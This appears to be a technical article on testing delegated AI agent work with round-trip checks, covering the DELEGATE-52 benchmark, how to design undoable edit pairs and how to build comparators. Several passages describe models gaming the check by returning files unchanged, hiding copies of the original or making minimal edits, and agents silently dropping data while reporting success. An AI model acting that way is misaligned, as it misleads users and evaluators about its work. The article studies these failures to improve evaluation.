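# Round-trip consistency checks for long-running delegated agent work

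## Delegated agent work and the round-trip check

A round-trip check tests how faithfully an AI agent handles a file. The tester asks the agent to change the file, then asks it to undo the change, and compares the result with the original file. Nobody has to know what the changed file should look like, so the method appeals to people who want some assurance about work they have no time to read. The working definition of an agent in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents.

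In delegated work, a user gives an agent some files and an instruction, and the agent makes many changes over hours or several sessions without anyone reading each one. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* defines such work as multi-step changes to important documents, spreadsheets or code "with limited human verification between steps". The notes follow up on DELEGATE-52, the largest study of the round-trip method. The user hands over decisions as well as labour. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that an instruction like "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to decide what the task means, which steps to take and what to report afterwards. The user therefore also depends on the agent for an account of what happened to the files.

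People are delegating more, at least in programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegated the task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% by August, according to company figures cited by Mittal and colleagues. Anthropic later measured how long the agent works before it stops. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still supervising the agent, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But users interrupt when they see something going wrong, so they have no reason to step in when a faulty change looks fine.

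### Errors that nobody notices

Silent fidelity loss occurs when an agent deletes, alters or invents content while working, without reporting it and without any error appearing. Suppose a charity asks an agent to prepare a survey file for analysis, and the agent drops every row with a blank in it. If older respondents tended to skip the income question, the file now describes a younger population than the charity surveyed. The file still opens, the charts still display, and the agent reports that the data is ready. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses dropping records like these as an example of a decision that users should verify.

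A short program could find the missing rows in a second by comparing the new file with a correct version, but a user who had a correct version would have had no reason to delegate. Comparing the new file with the old one lists every difference, and somebody has to separate the changes the user asked for from the unwanted ones. After a large reorganisation, nearly every line has moved, so this sorting takes about as long as doing the job by hand. The user can then only look over the result and judge whether it seems right.

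People often fail to notice when an agent's work doesn't meet the requirements. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers had set up the agent to deliver code with a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants could reread the full requirements at any time, and the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

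Each of these tasks involved a single function, which is far less to read than an afternoon of edits to a set of accounts, so the catch rate on long delegated work could well be lower. Participants' vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is worrying for long sessions in which most of the work is correct.

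Users' working habits do not offer much more protection. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished, and one interviewee admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who rely on quick scans let subtle errors through, especially on longer and more complex tasks. The 73 experienced users questioned by Mittal and colleagues rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice, but the study did not test what they would notice.

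Automated tests help mainly with errors that someone has already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of silent failures in one live agent system. Its operators had thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks, which stopped 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented no new ones. The best detector was a person reading the output, a step that delegated work omits.

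### A ledger, split and merged

The round-trip check uses the starting file in place of the missing answer. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which introduced DELEGATE-52, illustrates the idea with the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward edit, the change the user wants, is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. The inverse edit is the instruction to merge the files back into one in date order, which should undo the forward edit exactly. A made-up ledger of four entries is enough to follow the steps by hand.

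| Date | Expense | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Train tickets | Travel | $84 |
| 5 March | Workshop lunch | Food | $62 |
| 9 March | Laptop charger | Equipment | $35 |
| 12 March | Hotel | Travel | $210 |

This is the original. The agent carries out the forward edit and delivers three files, one with $294 of travel expenses, one with $62 of food expenses, and one with $35 of equipment expenses. Together, these are called the edited file. The tester then opens a fresh session and gives the agent only a copy of the edited file and the inverse edit as its instruction. The session must be fresh because an agent that could still see the original could simply copy it. The agent's output in this session is called the restored file.

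The last part is the comparator, which scores how similar the restored file is to the original. A crude comparator matches the two character by character. A better one reads both ledgers into lists of transactions and compares the lists, so a wrong amount lowers the score considerably but a stray space has no effect. Suppose the agent lost the laptop charger during the split. The restored ledger then has three of the original four entries, and a comparator that counts matching entries returns 0.75. The tester learns that something is missing without anyone having to prepare a correct set of category files.

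In symbols, let $M$ be the agent, $s$ the original, $t$ the edited file and $\hat{s}$ the restored file. With $x^{\rightarrow}$ for the forward edit, $x^{\leftarrow}$ for the inverse edit and $\mathrm{sim}$ for the comparator,

$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}).$$

The comparator takes $s$ and $\hat{s}$ as inputs, but not $t$. This saves work, because scoring $t$ would require somebody to specify what $t$ should be. However, it also means that the check scores the restored file rather than the edited file the user keeps. For example, Hack Club's treasurer wants the category files for the people who manage each budget, and can throw away the restored ledger as soon as the comparator has finished with it.

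### Origins and uses

Round-trip checks are much older than AI agents. Survey researchers who need a questionnaire in a second language have one translator translate it and another, who has not seen the original, translate it back. They then look for questions whose meaning has changed. People who cannot read the target language do the same with machine translation, though studies have disagreed about how well the returned text predicts the quality of the outgoing translation. Translation researchers have also used back-translation to train models. From 2015 they used it to generate extra training data, and from 2016 they trained a forward and a backward model together based on how well sentences were preserved after a round trip. Programmers use encode-then-decode tests, in which they save a record to disk, load it again and assert that the two records are equal. Both directions in these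 tests are usually code that does the same thing every time, whereas an agent can fail in either direction and differently on each run. Laban and colleagues adapted their version from machine translation. Others had already used chains of reversible changes to test whether language models are consistent, and Laban and colleagues extended the chains across many professions to imitate long delegated work.

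Testers can use the check as a benchmark before anyone trusts the agent with real files. One such benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields. Three leading models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content, on average, over 20 edits. The check avoids the need for model answers to the benchmark's 2,125 edit tasks, which would have required experts in fields ranging from crystallography to music notation. Testers don't keep the edited files, and they are measuring the agent's general reliability, so a few undeserved passes do little harm to a ranking if every model gets a similar share of them.

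A spot check on work in progress leaves less room for error, because it concerns one file that somebody is about to rely on. The tester asks for the inverse edit on a copy of the delivered file and checks the score before accepting the agent's work. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that modify their own harness, the software around the model. The system tries a proposed modification on a range of test states, undoes it, and accepts the modification only if the states are restored. If a state is not restored during development, the model receives a diagnosis of what differs. EvoUndo is meant to keep modifications recoverable, so the undo directly tests what its designers want. But a treasurer who runs the same procedure on a split ledger wants to know whether the split was right, and has to infer that from the undo.

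Developers can also use the score to train a model, by rewarding it for how much of the original it restores. Laban and colleagues suggest that their 52 fields could be used this way, but warn that a model might learn to leave the file unchanged or to store copies of the original in the edited file, since either makes the original easy to restore. Passing the check this way is a bigger problem in training than on a benchmark, because the reward reinforces the behaviour.

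In each case the tester judges the edited file by the restored one, and the four-entry ledger shows how this can fail. If the agent keeps every entry but puts the hotel in the food file, the totals come to $84 for travel and $272 for food, and both are wrong. Merging by date still puts the hotel back at 12 March, so the restored ledger matches the original and the score is 1, even though the treasurer sends out two wrong budgets.

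Laban and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how well content survives cycles of editing, not as a grade for any single edit. Microsoft notes that the study's measure of corruption did not include task completion. When the researchers inspected the files by hand, they found that low scores corresponded to real loss or corruption, which is a reason to take a failed check seriously. But a user deciding whether to accept a file unread mostly needs to know whether the edited file is sound when the restored file matches the original.

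## Writing edits that can be undone exactly

A round-trip check needs a forward edit that somebody would want and an inverse edit that restores the original. Even a flawless agent fails if the inverse edit omits something needed to rebuild the file, while a change that is trivial to reverse lets a careless agent pass. Laban and colleagues followed nine design rules when writing the edit pairs for DELEGATE-52, most of which guard against one of these two outcomes. The benchmark has about six work environments for each field, each consisting of one real document, about seven edits to it, and some related files that the agent should leave alone.

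### A real file and a plausible request

The tester starts by choosing a file. Laban and colleagues found most of their files on GitHub and kept documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read). They excluded templates, teaching examples and very famous documents, because a model could restore a memorised document even after ruining it. For *ConsistencyChecker*, an earlier test built on reversible changes, Hong, Yu and You (2025) dealt with memorisation by having a language model write new starting texts, such as a 400-word paragraph in the style of a news website. A model-written ledger would probably be too tidy. Real accounts contain refunds, duplicate payments and odd notes, which an agent is more likely to mishandle.

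The tester then needs a request. For each document, Laban and colleagues listed three to five people who might use it and the changes each would plausibly ask for. Language models did much of the drafting. For a ledger, the list included an auditor, a grant writer and a board treasurer. Starting from people helps testers avoid changes that are exactly reversible but that nobody wants. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026), for instance, tests models on compression algorithms such as run-length encoding, which turns "aaaab" into "4a1b". Decompression recovers the text exactly, but a treasurer would not ask an agent to encode the accounts this way.

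One of the nine rules therefore requires edits to be specific to the field. Without it, DELEGATE-52 could measure the same general text skills in all 52 fields. The benchmark also leaves out jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

### Checking that there is a way back

Another rule requires every edit to be fully reversible. To check this, the tester can ask whether a perfect worker, given only the edited file and the inverse edit, could produce the original without guessing.

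The four-entry ledger passes because every entry has a different date. If the workshop lunch had also taken place on 3 March, splitting the ledger would put the train tickets in the travel file and the lunch in the food file, with nothing to show which came first in the original. Merging by date could then produce two different ledgers, and even a perfect worker would pick the wrong one half the time. This matters only if the comparator checks the order of entries within a day.

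Converting the ledger to euros, another edit in DELEGATE-52's accounting example, can lose information in a less obvious way. At a rate of 0.92, $84.06 and $84.07 both round to €77.34, so a worker converting back cannot tell which amount was in the ledger. The tester could avoid this by asking for four decimal places or using a ledger in whole dollars.

In both cases, two different originals lead to the same edited file. Write $\sigma$ for the change that a perfect worker would make. An exact inverse exists only if $\sigma$ is one-to-one, which means that

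$$\sigma(s_1) = \sigma(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 = s_2$$

for any two files $s_1$ and $s_2$ that the tester might have started with. So a practical way to test a pair is to try to invent a second original that would produce the same edited file.

Programmers face this problem when they build software that shows part of some data and lets the user edit it. Matsuda, Nguyen and Wang (2026) describe the usual solution, called a lens, in *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)*. A lens is a pair of functions: *get* extracts a view from the full data, and *put* carries changes in the view back. In one of their examples, the data is a to-do list and the view shows only unfinished tasks. The view omits a finished task, walking the dog, so *put* needs the original list as well as the changed view to rebuild the full list. A round-trip check can't use this solution, because the agent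 must not see the original.

### Saving what the edit throws away

Instead, the tester can ask the agent to save the missing information as it works. Reordering a document's sections destroys their old order, so Laban and colleagues have the agent write that order to a separate file, `original_order.csv`, and use it to put the sections back in the inverse edit. Their rules require ordering information like this whenever an edit splits or merges files. For the ledger, the agent could number the entries before splitting them in the forward edit, then merge them by number in the inverse edit, which would settle the order of the two payments on 3 March.

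Nishida, Palacios and Vidal (2017), in *Reversible Computation in Term Rewriting*, trace the idea of reversible computation to Rolf Landauer, who argued that any computer becomes reversible if it saves the history of its computation. That history takes up storage that eventually has to be cleared. Charles Bennett improved the scheme so that the machine deletes the history and ends with only its output and the original input. In a round-trip check, that would mean keeping a copy of the original, so the undo would show only that the agent can copy. Nishida and colleagues' method is closer to what a tester needs. At each step, it saves which rule the program applied, where it applied it, and any values the rule erased.

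Let $r(s)$ be the record kept of the original file $s$. An edit can be undone exactly if the edited file and $r(s)$ together determine $s$, even if the edited file alone does not. The record can be very small. For example, a list of ten numbers is enough to undo a reordering of ten sections, although there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Setting $r(s) = s$ makes every edit reversible but makes the check worthless. Most requests need a record between these two extremes.

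| Request | What the edited file no longer shows | Record needed | What the round trip still tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the sections of a report | The old order | A list of section numbers | Whether the text of each section survived |
| Remove incomplete rows from a survey | The removed rows | Those rows and their positions | Whether the agent kept every row somewhere |
| Summarise a report | Most of the detail | Nearly the whole report | Little more than copying |

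Asking an agent to keep even a small record changes the task. A user who wants the sections of a report reordered seldom also asks for a file listing the old order. The extra instruction could raise or lower the score. The agent may reorder the report correctly but make a mistake in the list, and then the check fails although the report is fine. Or the agent may lose fewer sections than usual because it had to list them all before moving any. Laban and colleagues say they use record-keeping extensively, but they do not separate its effect from the rest of the score. A tester worried about this could also run the request without the record and compare the two edited reports.

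If an agent asked to delete incomplete survey rows moves them to a second file so the edit can be undone, it has not deleted them. A charity might well prefer this, since it could then see that most of the removed rows came from older respondents. But if the law requires the charity to delete personal data, saving the rows defeats the purpose.

### Closing off shortcuts

An agent can also restore the original without having done the work. It can return the file unchanged or, when the forward edit only adds text, delete whatever was added. For example, if a treasurer asks for a table of totals at the end of the ledger, the inverse edit is to remove the table, which restores the original even if every total is wrong. The edited file in such cases is $[s, \sigma'(s)]$, where $s$ is the original and $\sigma'(s)$ is the added text.

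Three of the nine rules require edits to transform existing content, not just add to it. For example, an edit may add a section to a report if it also rearranges the others. The check still can't test the new section's quality, because the inverse edit removes it. Hong and colleagues describe one pair, adding logging to a program and then removing it, that would probably not qualify under these rules. That pair can test whether the agent broke the program while adding the logging, but not whether the logging works.

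The instructions must also be in natural language, like a user's request, and must not mention that the change will later be undone. An agent that expects an undo request has a reason to make the smallest change it can, or to hide a copy of the original in the edited file. Laban and colleagues did not run the same edits with and without a warning, so the rule's effect is unknown. Record-keeping can also weaken the rule, because a capable model told to save the original order may infer why the tester wants the file, even if the instruction never mentions undoing.

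A known weakness of round-trip tests is that a model can pass by hiding a copy of the original. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had models describe code in words and then rewrite it from the description. They point out that a model could repeat the code instead of describing it, then copy it back for a perfect score, though they think this unlikely unless developers train the model on that score. They capped descriptions at 128 characters, which leaves little room for repeating code. Such a cap wouldn't work for most file edits, because an edited ledger, for example, has to be about as long as the original. The tester can still check for a file that has doubled in size or extra files that nobody requested.

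A second safeguard from the same study is easier to apply to file edits. Allamanis and colleagues also ran the return step with an uninformative description, such as "TODO: Implement", and subtracted that score from the score with the real description. On a standard set of programming problems, PaLM 2-S restored 8.3% of functions from its own descriptions and slightly more without them, so its score was no evidence that it could describe code. For a file edit, the tester could give the agent the inverse edit with an empty file. Anything the agent restores must have come from memory or from the wording of the inverse edit.

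The inverse edit can easily reveal too much. An instruction to merge `travel.ledger`, `food.ledger` and `equipment.ledger` reveals the categories, and it fails if the agent chose other names during the split. Where filenames should stay hidden, the rules call for a wildcard such as `*.ledger`, which matches any file with that ending. But a wildcard can match too much. "Merge all CSV files" would include an unrelated CSV file in the folder, and Laban and colleagues fixed some such cases by going back to exact filenames.

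Fresh sessions prevent the agent from seeing the original, but Laban and colleagues use them because real delegated work is often spread over several days or several people, and nobody has the full history. Each instruction therefore has to make sense alone. If the forward edit converts dollars to euros at 0.92, that rate has to appear in the inverse instruction or the edited file. Fresh sessions also exclude the corrections that users often make, such as asking the agent to change the third ingredient after all. If the agent can search old versions of the file or its own saved notes, a new conversation is not enough, so the tester should also run the inverse edit in a folder that contains only the edited file.

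To see whether models took shortcuts anyway, the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 steps. The tested model had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, though not necessarily correctly. Only 3.0% of steps returned an unchanged file, an almost empty one or unrelated content. Partial attempts made up 16.7% of steps and probably inflate the scores, since a half-finished edit is easier to undo. The researchers sampled steps from across the range of scores, so these are not the rates in a typical run.

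Pairs must also work in any order if the tester wants to run several in sequence on one file. Suppose one pair removes the entry numbers from a ledger and then restores them in a different format, which the comparator accepts. A second pair that identifies entries by their original numbers then works only if it runs first. An exact inverse would avoid this problem, but comparators usually accept small differences, and a later edit may depend on the details that changed.

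### Trial runs

Careful rules do not prevent every bad pair, so Laban and colleagues tested each one before using it. They also had a language model cut the instructions down to what a real user would bother to write, which could easily remove a detail the inverse edit needed. GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini then ran every pair five times. If both scored under 80%, the researchers flagged the pair, and a language model classified the likely cause.

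- The restored file was correct, but the comparator did not recognise it. The researchers changed the comparator to accept harmless differences.
- The instructions made the round trip impossible, even for a perfect model. They rewrote the pair or deleted it.
- The instructions were sound, and the models had made mistakes.

They repeated the runs after each set of fixes until the problems were gone.

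The second model and the repeated runs help because a pair with a low score may be hard rather than impossible, and one good result is enough to show that it is possible. In the trial runs, GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits that involved one kind of operation, such as sorting or classifying, and 82.6% on edits that combined five. Deleting every low-scoring pair would have removed some of the most useful tests.

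Pairs with small flaws can go unnoticed. If the wording of a pair makes 5% of a file unrecoverable, a perfect model scores 95% and nobody flags the pair. Such pairs seem to do limited damage, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the main experiment, averaged 96.8% after one round trip. Unless it correctly guessed some of the missing content, impossible pairs and comparator faults lowered its score by at most about three points per round trip on average.

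The 80% threshold also doesn't filter out pairs that are too easy, since those score well. A final set of 23 automated checks looked for some other faults, including wording that revealed the coming undo and comparators that gave an original a score below 1 when comparing it with itself. Someone checking a single live file can run a smaller test by giving the same pair to a second model. If both models fail, the tester should reread the instructions before blaming the agent.

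### Requests with no exact inverse

Some common requests do not fit the method. Summarising a report discards most of it, and the same summary could come from many different reports. Nobody can recover deleted content from the edited file. Restyling has a similar problem, because making a formal letter friendly and then formal again will not bring back the original sentences. Laban and colleagues also exclude requests with many valid answers, such as "make this recipe more appealing", because no inverse edit could fit them all. Actions outside the file, such as sending an email, raise separate problems.

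One message often mixes several kinds of request. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether language models can anticipate users' edit requests, has a model split each request into its separate requirements to help judge whether two requests are equivalent. "Make it shorter" contains one requirement, which has no exact inverse. "Use Australian addresses, remove the numbering and give me 100 entries" contains three. Plain numbering is easy to restore by counting, but nobody could work out the old addresses from the new ones. If the list had fewer than 100 entries, the agent only adds some, and removing them undoes the change. If it had more, the agent has to delete some, and they can't be recovered from the new list. A round-trip check could cover the numbering but would miss most of what the user cares about.

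No published figure gives the share of delegated work that this excludes. The nearest evidence is a study of ChatGPT messages. According to a Harvard summary of the study, writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those ask the model to modify existing text. That is roughly 27% of work-related messages, but many of these requests have no exact inverse. Harvard includes critiquing and summarising in this group, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* also lists translation, which rarely returns the same wording after a round trip. The study also covers chatbot messages rather than long agent jobs, where reorganising files and editing code may be more common. To find out how much of their own work the method covers, testers would have to sort a sample of their past requests by hand.

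## Comparing the restored file with the original

A restored file often differs from the original even when the agent has lost nothing important. After merging the ledger, the agent may have written "$84.00" for "$84" or left a blank line at the end. Some comparators reject intact files because of such differences, and others accept damaged files.

### Byte equality, text overlap, embeddings and AI judges

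The strictest comparator checks whether the two files match byte for byte. A match proves that the restored file is complete, but a single extra space causes a failure, and a failure doesn't show how much is wrong. This check suits programmers' encode-then-decode tests, but an agent that rewrites a whole file will probably introduce some harmless variation, so many of the failures would not indicate real damage.

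A comparator that allows some variation can still be too strict. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a chart in which an agent entered the approved electricity figure exactly, as 20.075477 million megawatt-hours. The checker's reference value was 20.0755 million, and it allowed a difference of only about one part in 100 million, so it rejected the more accurate number.

Text-overlap measures give partial credit. The Levenshtein ratio counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both weigh a change by how much text it affects, which can differ greatly from how much it matters. Changing the hotel bill from $210 to $270 alters one character, so in a ledger of 10,000 characters the Levenshtein ratio would be 0.9999. Moving the hotel entry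 to the top of the file lowers the ratio far more, although the accounts still add up.

If the file is a program, the tester can run it instead of comparing the text. Running it ignores differences in wording and layout, but catches only faults that the tests exercise. It can also be slow. *Excision Score* (2025) cites one team that needed two days to evaluate about 300 programming tasks, and another that evaluated 500 in an hour on powerful hardware. Both figures include the time the models took to write the code.

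Embeddings are more forgiving about wording. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The comparator then measures the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

A comparator that relies on embeddings can score a reworded report close to 1, but it can also give that score to a report with the wrong figures. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the question closer to the right answer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worst on four-digit whole numbers, which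 are common in accounts. The test is harder than a comparator's job in one way, because the model has to relate 20% to "over 15%", while a comparator only has to detect that two numbers differ. But a number makes up a large part of a one-line answer and almost none of a 5,000-token file, so the comparator could easily miss a changed number.

BERTScore, a related measure, matches the two texts token by token. The version that Laban and colleagues tried uses only the first 512 tokens, so damage after that point doesn't affect the score. This limit excludes about three-quarters of a 2,000-token document and nine-tenths of a 5,000-token one.

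The tester can also ask a language model to read both files and rate how equivalent they are. The model can accept 0.2 kg in place of 200 g without a handwritten rule about units, but it may overlook a changed number in a long file that otherwise looks right.

### Parsing the file first

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparator for each of their 52 fields. Each one works in two steps. A parser converts both files into structured data, and a similarity function compares the data and returns a score from 0 to 1. For a recipe, the parser extracts the ingredients (each with a name, a quantity and a unit), the steps and any tips. If $I$, $S$ and $T$ are the scores for these three parts, then

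$$\mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}) = 0.40\,I + 0.40\,S + 0.20\,T.$$

Shuffling the ingredient list or writing 0.2 kg for 200 g leaves the score at 1, while changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers it. The researchers used existing software where they could, such as a chess library to read game records. Some comparators tidy the file before parsing it, so extra spaces or a different style of quotation mark don't count as errors.

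To check that a comparator was sensitive enough, they removed parts of a document and scored what was left. If they removed $K$ of the document's $N$ blocks, the score had to satisfy

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, s_{-K}) \le 1 - \frac{K}{N},$$

where $s_{-K}$ is the document without those blocks. In the four-entry ledger, removing the laptop charger has to bring the score down to 0.75 or lower.

A comparator that only counts entries can pass this test. It would return 0.75 for the ledger without the charger, as required, but it would also return 1 for a ledger in which every amount was wrong. The test covers missing content but not altered content, and the strongest models in DELEGATE-52 altered content more than they deleted it. A tester can check for altered content by changing $K$ entries instead of removing them and requiring at least the same drop in score. Useful changes include swapping two digits,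 putting a payment in the wrong category and replacing one name with another.

The test also sets no lower limit, so a comparator that returned 0 for any imperfect file would pass. To find comparators that were too harsh, the researchers inspected round trips that scored below 0.1 and loosened the comparator if it had rejected a correct file. This inspection would have missed comparators that were too lenient, because they would have produced high scores. The repairs made the comparators more tolerant, and the removal test was the main protection against making them too tolerant.

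### How well the methods agree

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a generic method could have replaced them. They sampled 9,851 restored files, spread across the fields and the range of scores, and rescored them with eight generic methods. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the parsers' scores. A correlation of 1 means both put the files in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Any method can recognise a file that has lost most of its content, so they also reported results for a hard subset of about 4,600 files whose length was within 20% of the original's.

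GPT 5.4, used as a judge, agreed most closely with the parser, with a correlation of 0.634 on all files and 0.474 on the hard subset. On the hard subset, the text-overlap measures and a small embedding model reached about 0.40, and BERTScore reached 0.284. Text overlap scored intact files too low when the agent had harmlessly changed the wording, while embeddings and judges scored damaged files too high because they looked similar to the originals overall. The researchers rejected GPT 5.4 partly because of its price, about $4 per 1,000 judgments, which adds up over a benchmark. Checking a single file would cost less than half a cent.

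The comparison uses the researchers' own parser as its standard, rather than human judgement. A low correlation could therefore mean that the generic method is wrong, the parser is wrong, or both. If a judge gave a file a lower score for its ruined layout and the parser ignored layout, the disagreement would count against the judge. The researchers also ranked files from all 52 fields together, and a score of 0.8 may not mean the same amount of damage in a chess record as in a recipe. Even a judge that ordered the files perfectly within each field could therefore get a correlation below 1. The study shows that the generic methods can't replace these parsers, but it gives no direct evidence that the parsers' scores match human judgement.

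*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic methods of checking agent-edited Word documents against human judgments. Three people opened the documents in Word and judged whether the agent had carried out the instruction. Excluding invalid files and those without a clear majority left 167 correct documents and 91 wrong ones. These judgments covered requested edits rather than restored files, but every method except an AI judge compared the agent's file with a correct version, as a round-trip comparator compares the restored file with the original.

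| Method | Wrong documents accepted | Correct documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of selected properties, read through Word | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| Word's own document comparison | 2.2% | 59.9% |
| Page images with a similarity of at least 0.99 | 45.1% | 16.2% |
| Page images with a similarity of at least 0.999 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge, without the correct version | 12.1% | 12.0% |

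Word's comparison accepted almost no wrong documents, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. For example, it reported every SmartArt diagram (a ready-made graphic such as a flow chart) as one deletion and one insertion, whether or not the edit was right. Comparing images of the pages was much more lenient at the lower threshold, accepting 45.1% of wrong documents. Raising the threshold by less than 0.01 cut that share to 7.7% but led to more correct documents being rejected. Image comparison also misses differences that don't show on the page, such as bullet characters that an agent typed instead of creating a real list.

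The property checks scored 0.999 on both measures, better than the image comparison, but as with parsers, somebody has to decide in advance what to check. GPT-6 Astra needed no such preparation and rejected the fewest correct documents, but it accepted 11 of the 91 wrong ones, while the property checks accepted 5. It is a newer model than the judge in the DELEGATE-52 comparison and had tools for analysing documents, so the earlier result may understate what AI judges can now do. However, the documents were built to test single commands or short combinations of them, and a judge may find it harder to spot one wrong amount in a long ledger.

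A pass mark that suits one comparator can be useless for another. For photographs, Laban and colleagues combined measures of structure, colour and individual pixels, and found that light blurring or ordinary image compression lowered the score to between 0.87 and 0.97. A pass mark of 0.98 would therefore fail a photograph that had only been compressed. The tester should score a few harmless variations of the original and a few damaged copies before choosing a pass mark.

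### Every tolerance is a blind spot

A comparator ignores harmless differences by discarding some of the information in the file. If $p$ is the parser and $f$ the similarity function, the score is $f(p(s), p(\hat{s}))$. Whenever

$$p(s) = p(\hat{s}),$$

the comparator treats the files as identical and gives full marks, however carefully someone has designed $f$. The parser discards the same information whether the difference is harmless or serious.

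| What the comparator ignores | A harmless difference | Damage that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Shuffled ingredients | A ranked list of job applicants in the wrong order |
| Comments | A reworded note in a program | A missing note that explains why a payment was refunded |
| Formatting | A different font | Lost highlighting that marked the unpaid invoices |
| Formulas, if it compares only values | A total calculated with a different formula | A typed-in total that no longer updates |

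Microsoft says the DELEGATE-52 comparators focus on meaningful changes rather than formatting or style. That is reasonable for a benchmark of plain-text files, but a company that marks unpaid invoices in yellow may consider the colour meaningful. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that errors in anything a parser fails to capture go undetected, and expect this to bias their scores slightly.

Even a sensible tolerance can hide a difference that matters later. The comparator in *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, treats formatting applied directly to text as equivalent to the same formatting set by a document-wide style. The two look identical on the page, but if the user later changes the style to make every heading blue, headings with a directly applied colour will keep their old colour.

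A tester can limit these blind spots by running a strict comparison alongside the tolerant one. Nobody requested any differences between the original and the restored file, so a good round trip should produce only a short list of them. The tester can check that list for changes that the parser ignored but the user would care about. Neither comparison can reveal an error that the inverse edit has erased.

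### One wrong ingredient in 25

A comparator can detect an error and still give it too little weight. Take an invented recipe with 25 ingredients that share the 40% weight equally. In the restored file, peanut oil has replaced sunflower oil, and the comparator gives no credit for that ingredient. Everything else is perfect. The error costs

$$\frac{0.40}{25} = 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, so the file scores 98.4. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it averages at least 98% after 20 edits. A model that made this mistake in every such recipe would still qualify, although the dish could kill someone with a peanut allergy. Getting the garnish wrong would cost the same 1.6 points. The researchers' label of "critical failure" would not apply either, since they reserve it for round trips that lose at least 10 points.

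The removal test might expose this weighting, depending on what the tester counts as a block. If each of the 25 ingredients is a block, removing one has to lower the score to 96% or less, so this comparator would fail by returning 98.4%. But the required loss is only $1/N$ for a file with $N$ blocks, so it shrinks as the file grows. In a ledger with 100 entries, a comparator can return 99% with one payment missing and still pass. Any file with 50 or more blocks can lose one and still score at least 98%.

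Averages also hid failures when Wu and Wu tested their checkers for office files. They prepared 50 files in which the requested change was correct but something unrelated had also changed. The files averaged 90 out of 100, although every one broke the instruction to leave other content alone. Later, two agents both averaged 96 on 20 spreadsheet tasks. One had 19 perfect results and a single bad failure, which must have scored 20 to produce that average. The other had 12 perfect results and lost 10 points on each of the remaining eight, where a hidden worksheet had become visible. The averages alone would make the two agents look equally reliable.

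One remedy is to name some fields that must match. If $C$ is the set of these fields, the file passes only if

$$\prod_{j \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{field } j \text{ matches}] = 1,$$

where each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch fails the file regardless of its average. For a ledger, the set might contain the amounts, dates and payees. For a recipe, it might contain the ingredient names and quantities. The average can then describe the less important content.

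The list of must-match fields should be short. Wu and Wu required every check to pass, and on their hardest 50 tasks all three agents they tested scored zero, even though their averages ranged from about 44 to 51. A tester can't use such a result to rank the agents or tell whether one is improving. Each added must-match check also makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 such checks each wrongly fail 1% of sound files, independently of one another, about 18% of sound files will fail at least one.

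Testers should also report each component separately, as Wu and Wu recommend for their own checks. The report on the invented recipe would then list 24 of 25 ingredients as correct, all steps and tips as intact, and sunflower oil as changed to peanut oil. A cook can act on that change without knowing how the comparator weights ingredients.

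## Running repeated round trips and reading the scores

A single round trip tests one change. An agent that looks after a charity's accounts for a year will change them many times, and an entry it loses in January will still be missing in December. The tester can run several round trips in sequence on the same file to see how damage builds up.

### How a relay works

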